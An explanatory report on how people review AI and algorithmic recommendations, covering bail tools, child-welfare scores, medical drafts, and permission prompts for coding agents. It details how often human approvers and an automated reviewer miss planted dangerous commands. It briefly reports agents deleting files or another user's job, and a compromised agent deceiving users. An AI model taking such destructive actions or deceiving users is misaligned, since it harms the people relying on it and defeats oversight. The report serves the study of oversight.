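| No extra cost | 0.15 × 4 = 0.60 | 0.85 × 1 = 0.85 | Risky |
| Extra cost of 5 | 0.15 × 9 = 1.35 | 0.85 × 1 = 0.85 | Safe |

Her beliefs haven't changed. Her employer, which doesn't bear the extra cost, loses 0.25 on average because she played safe. The 0.15 is her estimate after hearing the recommendation and accounting for any information in it, so more evidence that the AI might be wrong will help only if it lowers that estimate below 0.10.

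The extra penalty can come from outside, such as an audit or a reprimand. It can also come from loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one values an equal gain. People measure gains and losses from a reference point, and McLaughlin and Spiess show that if the recommended action sets that point, loss aversion produces the same kind of extra penalty. It is therefore hard to tell from people's decisions alone whether blame or loss aversion is the cause. An experiment with fully anonymous decisions would remove the blame but keep the reference point.

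In this model, people who are nearly certain still override the recommendation, because they don't expect to be wrong. The distortion affects people in doubt, who may well have useful but inconclusive information. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings a person does worse with any recommendation than with none, which is one reason they suggest that systems should sometimes withhold recommendations.

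But the harm can be small. In their main example, the person and the machine each see a random number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is bad if the two add up to 1 or more. The machine recommends playing safe when its own number is above one half. With the losses used above, the person's average loss is 0.40 if she decides alone and 0.20 with the recommendation. If defying a "safe" recommendation carries the extra penalty of 5, she follows the advice too often and loses about 0.21 on average, which is still far less than she loses alone.

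### Bail decisions in Kentucky

Albright's study of about 131,000 Kentucky bail cases from March 2011 to June 2013 tests whether a recommendation changes decisions when it adds no new prediction. Throughout that time, a court officer scored each defendant from 0 to 24 on a checklist, mostly of criminal history, and phoned a judge, who set bail within a few minutes. The officer could tell the judge whether the score meant low risk (0 to 5), moderate risk (6 to 13) or high risk (14 and over).

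The June 2011 law recommended release without money bail only for defendants at low or moderate risk. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk". The legislature was asking for a big change, because 90 percent of defendants were at low or moderate risk but judges had been releasing only 32 percent of all defendants without money bail.

After the law, release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points among low- and moderate-risk defendants compared with high-risk defendants, an increase of about half from a base of 31 percent. The judges already knew the defendants' risk levels, which suggests that a recommendation affects decisions by more than the prediction it conveys.

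This estimate is probably too high, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may have ignored until then. Albright corrected for this by looking at defendants on either side of the cut-offs:

- **Between scores of 5 and 6**, the risk level changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap in leniency was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which implies that judges had already been using the risk levels in about 80 percent of cases.
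- **Between scores of 13 and 14**, both the risk level and the recommendation change. The gap grew from 6.5 points to 12.7, so the recommendation can account for at most 6.2 points.

After allowing for the 20 percent of cases in which judges hadn't used the levels, the recommendation's own effect is between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Only 16 percent of defendants just above the cut-off were released without money bail, so this is an increase of 30 to 40 percent for marginal cases. Albright also looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges could easily see without an algorithm that these defendants were low risk, yet lenient decisions rose by about 15 points, from 66 percent.

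Albright's explanation is that the recommendation shields judges from blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, she can say that she followed the legislature's advice. In the model of McLaughlin and Spiess, the penalty for a mistake is larger if the decision goes against the recommendation, whereas here it is smaller if the decision follows the recommendation. Suppose this protection halves *c*_II from 4 to 2. The threshold then rises from 0.20 to 0.33, and the judge releases a defendant with a 30 percent risk whom she would otherwise have held on money bail.

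The data fit this explanation, but they also fit others. Judges may have deferred to the legislature's view of how to weigh jail against risk, or felt a duty to respect a new law. Either would change decisions without changing predictions. The effort of overriding seems a less likely cause, because judges had to say very little to override.

Even with this cover, most judges usually overrode the law's default, which was to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the median Kentucky judge granted such release to only 37 percent of these defendants. Some judges granted it to more than 70 percent, and others almost never did.

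The share of these defendants who got out of jail before trial rose only from 63 to 67 percent, though it would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation. Within a couple of years, the share had fallen below its starting level.

These findings are compatible with Albright's, because a recommendation can make a rare decision much more common even if judges still reject it most of the time. A change in bail terms also has less effect on who gets out, because some defendants can pay money bail and be released anyway.

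Stevenson and Doleac point to the judges' incentives. Kentucky's circuit judges have to win elections, and voters are more likely to notice a released defendant who commits a crime than a harmless one who stays in jail. An algorithm's recommendation gives a judge some cover, but apparently not enough to outweigh the electoral risk. Virginia's legislature appoints the state's judges, and they behaved similarly when a risk tool recommended keeping low-risk offenders out of jail or prison. The median judge followed the recommendation about 40 percent of the time. So people sometimes override a default that is easy to accept when they have strong reasons of their own.

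### Language models accept defaults too

Cherep and colleagues gave the basket game to 14 language models, the newest from 2025. Most chose the default basket about half the time when it wasn't labelled as the default, much as people did. With the label, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and two other models chose it every time, and GPT-5 Mini chose it 99 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for people. Five stronger reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, did not differ significantly from people.

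How often a model took the default depended on the amount of reasoning as well as the model. GPT-5 took the default 99 percent of the time on its lowest reasoning setting. On a medium setting, GPT-5 and two other models took the default less often than people did.

*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) found a similar pattern in agents that shop through a graphical interface. The agents chose a given product about 50 percent of the time when nothing was preselected. When it was preselected, they chose it 92 percent of the time without reasoning and 86 percent with a high level of reasoning. More reasoning, however, made the agents more susceptible to the other nudge in the experiment, social influence.

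Language models show a strong default effect even though they don't get tired or have careers to protect, so the effect doesn't require fatigue or fear of blame. Models may have picked up the tendency from human writing. Cherep and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback, which can teach a model to agree with its users, may be another cause. An automated reviewer could have the same weakness if it treats another model's proposal as the option already chosen. More reasoning would probably help, but it would also make each review slower and more expensive.

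## How often do users of AI agents catch a bad action before approving it?

When Anthropic had a dangerous command planted among a coding agent's requests, fewer than one in seven people refused it. In other experiments, people caught between 39 and 66 percent of bad proposals. The results probably vary so much because the studies differ in how common bad proposals were and how easily people could recognise them.

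### What an approval rate can show

Coding agents provide the most data because they often ask for permission. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users of its agent Claude Code accept 93 percent of permission prompts. In August, Anthropic reported a figure of 97 percent and took it as a sign that many users approve by reflex. It also acknowledged that most of the prompts were probably for safe, routine commands.

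Because users approve 97 percent of prompts, they can catch at most three bad actions per hundred prompts. If one prompt in ten proposed a bad action, users would catch at most 30 percent of the bad actions, but if only one in a hundred did, they could catch anywhere from none to all of them. The rise in the approval rate from 93 to 97 percent is just as hard to interpret, since users may have become less attentive or the agent may have made fewer mistakes.

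Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the whole plans that the agent presents for approval, so they don't approve everything by reflex. They reject plans 13 times as often as commands, but that difference doesn't measure how carefully they read each. A plan contains many choices, and a user may reject a good plan because she wants something else. Plans are also easier to read than most commands.

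A bad command can look ordinary. In an example Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user told the agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. To catch the mistake, the person approving the command would have to check whose job it was. The approval log doesn't record whether they checked, so researchers who want to measure how often users catch bad actions usually plant some.

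### A dangerous command for 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the prompt's text had changed.

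The testers refused the command 13.6 percent of the time. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated reviewer, which blocked 89 percent. Anthropic's figures allow a full comparison:

| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Of the 116 bad commands that the automated reviewer allowed, the testers refused only six, or about 5 percent. If every command had needed approval from both, the catch rate would have risen only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. People might do better if they saw only the few commands that the automated reviewer found doubtful, but this study didn't test that.

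The testers' catch rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people at different points in a session. Anthropic doesn't explain in its article how the vendor chose when to show the command. If testers who clicked quickly tended to see it after more prompts, some of the drop would reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue.

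With 1,053 people, the 95 percent confidence interval for the overall rate runs from roughly 11.5 to 15.7 percent, so chance can't explain why it is so low. It is much less certain that the rate applies to ordinary users. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own code or data at risk, and some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved could do damage. Their skills are also unclear. Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in its text but "paid developers" in the chart caption that Willison (2026) reproduced.

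Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the study in the announcement that made the automated reviewer the default. The company didn't report how many safe commands the testers refused, so nobody can tell how well they distinguished safe commands from bad ones. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, accepts that automated review is better than asking people to approve every step, but points out that it still let through 11 percent of the commands.

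People may take more care with their own files, so the real catch rate could be higher than 13.6 percent. But real mistakes, like the job with the similar name, are often less obvious than a clearly dangerous command, which could make the rate lower.

A catch rate this low makes review less valuable. In the earlier example, where 2 percent of proposals are bad, lowering the assumed catch rate from 90 to 13.6 percent means a bad proposal would have to lose about $364, rather than $55, for review to break even. Reviewing payments like the $4,800 invoice would still be worthwhile, but the average gain per review would fall from about $85 to about $12.

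### When people look and still miss the fault

The testers may have missed the dangerous command because they barely read it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), people who did check an agent's work still often missed its mistakes.

One study gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks each. In every task, a coding agent wrote a function, and the programmer could read it, edit it, run it or question the agent before submitting it. Two of the six functions were correct. Two had a visible failure, in which automatic checks failed and a comment pointed to the fault. The other two had a silent defect, which passed the checks but violated a requirement. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

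Participants found and fixed 28 (39 percent) of the 71 silent defects for which there were usable results. They readily spotted the visible failures, but the study has no comparable catch rate for those failures because nobody could hand in a task until the checks passed.

In 65 of the 71 cases, people checked the code more than the study required, but much of this checking could not have revealed the fault. In one task, the agent's code for totalling members' charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example showed nothing wrong. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the mistake, because the total should be zero.

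In 35 cases, participants produced evidence of this kind. They didn't realise what it meant in five of those cases, and in four more they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. They fixed the defect in the remaining 26, and fixed another two defects without such a targeted test.

The catch rate varied widely with the defect and the person. Participants caught the refund error 75 percent of the time, but one in twelve caught a scheduling error that merged back-to-back classes. Beginners caught 17 percent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so knowing the subject seems to help people catch mistakes more than knowing the tool does.

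People usually couldn't tell when they had missed a defect. In 79 percent of the cases where a silent defect got through, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent longer on the tasks where they found the defect, an average of 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8, though some of that time probably went on fixing it.

People seem to catch more bad actions when they expect mistakes. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had done, and the catch rate rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second. Some participants said that learning about their failures had made them check more carefully, though practice may have helped too. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those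 11 cases come from just six people, so the effect may be much weaker than it looks.

The programmers in these tasks were judging finished code, which they could still correct, whereas a person who approves a deletion at a permission prompt may be unable to undo it. The programmers also had several minutes to examine each function, so a user who has to judge a similar function from a one-line request would probably do worse.

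### Why other experiments find higher catch rates

Three other sources from 2026 measured how often people approve bad actions, and all found much higher catch rates than Anthropic's.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's actions, half of which were unsafe. The 20 people who saw a conventional prompt, with only a short description of the action, approved 55 percent of the unsafe actions and 91.7 percent of the harmless ones. The prompt often gave them little information for judging the action. For example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient and file name look normal, but the file contains the raw invoice data. Reviewers who also saw the user's instructions and the agent's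 earlier steps approved fewer unsafe actions.

In Yan's (2026) *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people who don't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people whose approval was needed for every action let through 40.3 percent of the actions that overstepped, while 94 percent of the required actions went ahead. Only 20.6 percent allowed the agent to post publicly that the user was travelling, but 88.2 percent let it call the airport to confirm a flight. Many of them may have read that request and liked the idea, so an approval that the study counts as a miss doesn't always mean the person wasn't paying attention.

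The highest catch rate comes from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. According to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, players made 409,000 decisions and caught about two thirds of the threats. Its author stresses that the game is not an academic study, and many players came from a forum for programmers.

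| Source | What counted as bad | How common it was | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A clearly dangerous command | One prompt per session | 13.6 percent |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | A silent defect in finished code | One task in three | 39 percent |
| Hossain and colleagues | An action that broke the user's instructions | One action in two | 45 percent |
| Yan | An action beyond the assigned task | Seven actions in 18 | 60 percent |
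| scalex.dev | A command that threatened the user's system or secrets | About one command in three | 66 percent |

Players of the game missed only 11.7 percent of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the computer. Anthropic's testers missed 86.4 percent of commands that the company considered clearly dangerous. The two sets of commands may not be equally obvious, and the players may have been more skilled. Still, the difference suggests that many people can recognise a destructive command if they are looking for one. The game warned its players about threats, and about a third of the commands were threats, while the testers were busy with a coding task and had no reason to expect anything unusual.

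Even players who were looking for threats missed many of the less obvious ones. They approved 35 percent of commands that went outside the agent's task, such as reading a file of stored passwords and keys. The command "npm run analyze" sounds routine, but it runs a script that sends data to an outside server. Players approved it 64.7 percent of the time, even though the game showed the script's contents in a log just above the prompt.

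Suspicion also led players to block safe commands. They blocked one that clears out old build files 45 percent of the time. About 35 percent of players caught every threat, but only 21 percent did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

Everyday use is closer to Anthropic's test than to the other experiments in that bad proposals are rare and people are busy with something else. Users also seem less willing to reject actions. The reviewers who saw Hossain and colleagues' conventional prompt rejected 8.3 percent of the harmless actions alone, whereas Claude Code users reject 3 percent of all prompts. The higher catch rates in the table therefore probably overstate how often users catch bad actions in ordinary work, although the kinds of action differ. People notice even less when nothing prompts them to decide. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that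 only 8.6 percent of 303 participants noticed that a compromised agent was deceiving them.

### How carefully practitioners think they read

People who use agents at work describe themselves as more careful than the test results suggest. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, about a third said they skim them, and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

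Many users say they save their attention for risky requests. About 77 percent say they check more carefully when an agent wants to write or delete something or gain extra privileges, and 64 percent say they do so when a request is unexpected. This is sensible, because a user who really reviews this way could approve 97 percent of prompts with little thought and still catch most of the dangerous ones.

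Anthropic's testers did not manage this, even though their planted command should have stood out. Practitioners may be more careful with their own systems than the testers were with a test environment, or they may overestimate how carefully they read. The survey can't show whether either explanation is right because it didn't observe anyone's behaviour. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* seemed sincerely confident, but their confidence was a poor guide to whether they had found the defect.

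The survey supports the idea that attention declines with repetition. A third of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another described skipping review altogether when a deadline was three hours away. A few paid less attention because the agent was working in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can damage. That is often reasonable, so paying less attention doesn't always reduce safety.

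### Actions that nobody reviews

A catch rate includes only the proposals that users see, and many users have chosen to see fewer. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run certain commands without asking. Five percent of users allowed any command, and another 43 percent allowed the agent to run programs in a language such as Python, which gives it almost the same freedom. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

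Sixty-two percent had also turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands at some point, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. If bad actions were equally common in all sessions and people caught 13.6 percent of those they were asked to approve, the overall catch rate would fall to about 10 percent because a quarter of sessions had no prompts. Rules that allow whole classes of command without a prompt would lower it further.

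Users who stop approving each action may still supervise the agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a report on an Anthropic usage study from February 2026, says that new users approve actions automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and that this share rises with experience. But experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reposts Anthropic's text. They may be switching from approving each step to watching the work and stopping it when something looks wrong. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69 percent of respondents said they interrupt or redirect agents, and 52 percent said they check the result at the end.

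*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, published between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 described actual harm, and the others described possible attacks or weaknesses. Problems with user review contributed in 105 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the user got a prompt that didn't make clear what the command would do. Six reports involved both.

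So in these reports, a missing review was a more common problem than a poor one. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project. The uninformative prompts are closer to what Hossain and colleagues tested. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain any instructions.

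The reports can't provide a catch rate because people who stop a bad command rarely have anything to report. They also don't show how much riskier it is to turn prompts off. The 80 cases are 28 percent of the reports, but many users work without prompts, and Zhong and colleagues had no count of sessions without incidents. Weak software safeguards contributed to 218 reported incidents and model mistakes to 168, and often both contributed to the same incident.

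Users who catch a mistake afterwards can sometimes undo it easily. In 83 percent of the reports that show when users became aware of the harm, they noticed immediately. But among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered the files, 40 percent involved permanent loss, 29 percent took substantial work to repair, and only 31 percent were easy to undo, for example by restoring an earlier version of the code.

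## When professionals overrule a recommendation, are they right?

Professionals often overrule good recommendations along with bad ones, and some would make fewer mistakes if they never overruled any. Those who do better than the system usually have relevant information that it lacks.

A reviewer can fail by accepting a bad recommendation or by overruling a good one, and how well she avoids one error reveals little about how well she avoids the other. Suppose a tool makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations and ten are wrong. One reviewer overrules eight of the wrong ones and twelve of the right ones. She catches 80 percent of the tool's errors but ends up with 14 mistakes, four more than if she had accepted everything. A colleague overrules four of the wrong ones and one right one. He catches only 40 percent of the errors but ends up with seven mistakes.

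Researchers can plant bad recommendations and measure how often people catch them, as Anthropic did with its testers. Mistaken overrides are harder to measure in real work, because often nobody finds out what would have happened if the professional had followed the advice.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

A bail judge who releases a defendant against an algorithm's advice may learn she was wrong if he misses a court date or the police arrest him again. If she detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody can see what he would have done. Studying only released defendants can also mislead. If judges are good at spotting dangerous people with low risk scores and detain them, the low scorers they release will be less dangerous than low scorers as a whole, and the algorithm will look better than it is.

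A judge may also override a recommendation because she is more or less willing to take risks than the algorithm's designers, even if she agrees with its predictions. The Kentucky data show how often judges overrode the algorithm's recommendations, but not whether they were right.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that differences in leniency don't affect the result. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 13 of them miss court or face a new arrest, a rate of 16.25 percent. The algorithm would release the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores. If 11 of those would have missed court or faced a new arrest, its rate is 13.75 percent, and the judge has done worse by 2.5 percentage points.

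The 80 people with the lowest scores will include some whom the judge detained, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved. The court assigned cases to the judges on a given shift more or less at random, so every judge saw a similar mix of defendants, and some judges released nearly everyone. Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people she released, then extended the line to a release rate of 100 percent. They estimated that 14.7 percent of all defendants would miss court or face a new arrest if released. They repeated this for groups of defendants below various risk scores to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at each judge's release rate.

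### Most bail judges do worse than the algorithm

The study covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges heard in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. A simple points system scored each defendant's risk from 1 to 6 and recommended detention for those who scored 6, about 16 percent of cases. The judges overrode 12 percent of release recommendations and 54 percent of detention recommendations.

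On average, the misconduct rate among defendants the judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's at the same release rate. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and that 69 percent did worse than if they had released people at random. The 90 percent figure, which also appears in the *Review of Economic Studies* abstract, is fairly solid. It stayed above 85 percent when the researchers relied less on extrapolation, and it was 91 percent when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. The 69 percent figure is much less certain, with a margin of error from roughly 41 to 97 percent.

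The estimates also imply that judges detained safer people than they released. Among the 83 percent of defendants who were released, 15.9 percent missed court or were arrested again. For the rate among all defendants to be 14.7 percent, the rate among those detained would have to be only about 9 percent. That 9 percent figure could easily be off by ten points, so the detained defendants may have been the riskier group. But the estimate is hard to reconcile with the idea that judges were good at picking out dangerous people.

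Some of the apparent overrides were not decisions to detain, because the study counts a defendant as detained if the judge set money bail and he couldn't pay. The judges' report on each case contained nothing about the defendant's finances, so a judge who sets bail at $5,000 may expect one defendant to pay and another not to, and be wrong about both. Money bail sorts people partly by wealth, which could explain some of the judges' poor results.

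The remaining 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm, and luck doesn't seem to be the main reason. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. A judge whose predicted rate was one percentage point worse than the algorithm's in the earlier half was on average 0.69 points worse in the later half. The better judges overrode the algorithm as often as the others did, and for similar-looking defendants. Years of experience, gender, race, party and a law degree didn't predict which judges did better, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be among them.

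These comparisons generously count a judge as better if they had more than about a one in ten chance of beating the algorithm. As a group, the better judges had a misconduct rate 1.5 points below the algorithm's, while the others were 3.5 points above it. A rule that forbade overrides would therefore improve most judges' decisions and make the best judges' decisions worse.

### Hotline workers who noticed wrong scores

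The bail algorithm was working as designed, but a software fault gave a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, wrong scores for more than a year. The hotline's staff partly compensated for the errors.

Hotline workers decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. From August 2016, a tool used county records to give them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child would later enter care or be reported again. If the predicted risk of entering care was high enough, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it. A fault sometimes made the tool read facts about a family's history as zero. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen.

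Workers investigated 66 percent of all cases labeled "mandatory", but only 57 percent of those labeled that way by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of the cases whose score should have been higher and about 30 percent of the rest. They were about equally likely to investigate a case that should have been labeled "mandatory" no matter how low its displayed score was.

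The staff did pay attention to the tool. They investigated about 45 percent of reports both before and after it arrived, but shifted their investigations towards cases with high scores. Among cases that deserved the "mandatory" label, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent.

"Wrong" here means different from the tool's own corrected score, which is itself only a prediction. The investigation results give some independent support for the corrected score. In the group with displayed scores between 11 and 15, more than half of the investigated families whose score was too low later received services, compared with 15 percent of the other investigated families. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a social worker decided who received services and the comparison omits families that nobody investigated, just as outcomes are missing for detained defendants.

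De-Arteaga and colleagues found much weaker signs that workers noticed scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale. Workers still investigated 57 percent of the cases the tool mislabelled as mandatory. The label may therefore have led to some needless investigations, though some of these families may have needed one for reasons other than the score.

This result is compatible with the one for bail judges. The hotline tool had lost facts that workers could still look up and take into account when they overrode it. The bail algorithm had no such gap, so a judge could do better than it only by knowing more or by weighing the same facts better.

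### Doctors who correct AI drafts

Doctors can also overrule AI when they edit its draft replies to patients, though here they can correct part of a draft and keep the rest. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, asked nine eye surgeons in India to answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery. Three doctors answered each question: one from scratch, one by editing a draft from GPT-4o, and one by telling the model what to change.

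The doctors who could directly edit the drafts changed only 34 of the 144. They corrected some serious mistakes, such as a draft that told patients no needle goes into the eye during surgery and another that advised six hours of fasting when two are enough. But they often let smaller disagreements stand. One surgeon would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but left the draft's advice of one week because it was "not completely wrong".

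Leaving a draft alone usually did no harm. Other doctors, who didn't know how each answer was written, rated the edited answers more accurate, more complete and safer than those written from scratch. They rated 14 of the answers written from scratch as harmful, compared with 7 of those edited directly and 5 of those revised by instruction.

Doctors may also have changed so little because editing took effort. They spent an average of 28 seconds on an answer when they had a draft and 52 seconds when they didn't, but 50 seconds when they edited the draft. Editing a draft therefore took away nearly all the time it would have saved.

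Clinicians seem to accept fewer drafts in ordinary practice. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that in real-world pilots clinicians used few of the drafts and needed to edit nearly all of those they sent. Their caution could be sensible. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a physician checked 100 drafts from Stanford's messaging system and found at least one error in 57. The share among all drafts is probably lower, because the researchers filled half the sample with drafts that an automated check had flagged.

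The automated check also missed errors and raised false alarms. The better of two versions found 59 of the 102 individual errors that the physician identified, but it reported 75 others that the physician didn't consider errors.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

In these studies the errors arose naturally, so nobody can be sure how many the doctors missed. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which the researchers inserted errors themselves. The 44 doctors, who had 20 hours of training in the use of AI, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

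Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. The score averages all six cases, but the flawed advice contained errors in only three. If the errors affected only those three cases, they lowered scores on them by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70 percent of doctors in each group looked at the advice, so the effect on those who read it was probably larger.

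The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes another experiment, with 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy below what people achieved unaided.

Experience helps doctors resist bad advice, but not completely. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

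Doctors can also fail to use good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives their scores as 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Some doctors may have rejected correct answers, and others may never have received them because their questions were too narrow. Only the rejections would be wrongful overrides, and the scores don't distinguish them from the answers doctors never received.

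### Checking debt cases in Los Angeles

In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), people were much better at catching AI mistakes. A court can grant a default judgment when the person being sued doesn't respond, but in debt cases it must first check that the suing company's paperwork meets the legal requirements. The researchers built an AI assistant that judges whether each requirement is met and quotes the relevant passages. They had 66 law students review cases from the Los Angeles court, some with the assistant and some without.

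Students with the assistant judged requirements correctly more often than unaided students, by 5.3 percentage points (a relative increase of 6.0 percent), and took 25.9 percent less time. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted a few on requirements that unaided students judged correctly. The table shows the share of correct decisions for four of the seven requirements.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
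|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the claim is too old | 78 percent | 87 percent | 88 percent |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86 percent | 94 percent | 95 percent |
| Debtor's address | 85 percent | 89 percent | 92 percent |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90 percent | 93 percent | 91 percent |

The accuracy figures combine two kinds of failure, accepting bad cases and rejecting valid ones. The assistant's effect on the second was clearer, with wrongful rejections falling from 18 to 9 percent of valid cases. For defects serious enough to block a judgment, the share of bad cases that students rejected rose from 73 to 82 percent, but each group had only 11 such reviews, so the increase amounts to one extra catch. The assistant did help students catch more of the defects that should have reduced the amount owed, 17 out of 18 instead of 11.

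The students may have caught more mistakes than the radiologists because a claim about a payment date is easy to check against a quoted document. Judging a mammogram takes expertise, and there may be no single detail that proves the AI wrong.

### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well an AI performed alone and how well the two performed together. A person made the final decision in over 95 percent of the human-AI systems. The table gives the average differences in performance, measured in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), where 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

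| Comparison | Effect of combining |
|---|---|
| With people alone | +0.64 |
| With the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| With the better of the two, when people choose among fixed options | −0.27 |
| With the better of the two, when people create something, such as a text or image | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| With the better of the two, when people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| With the better of the two, when the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

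People usually did better with the AI than without it, but the two together usually did worse than whichever of them was better alone. The second comparison is demanding, because an employer may not know in advance which is better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that the pattern in the last two rows arises because people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

One experiment used the same design and equally accurate AIs for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. In identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. Apparently, the people identifying birds knew which of the AI's answers to reject, while those judging hotel reviews rejected too many correct ones.

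The bail results fit this pattern, as does the trial by Goh and colleagues. The default-judgment study looks like an exception. The assistant did better than unaided students on all seven requirements, but students using it did better than the assistant alone on six, by margins small enough to be due to chance. Relative skill may therefore matter less when checking an answer is easier than producing one.

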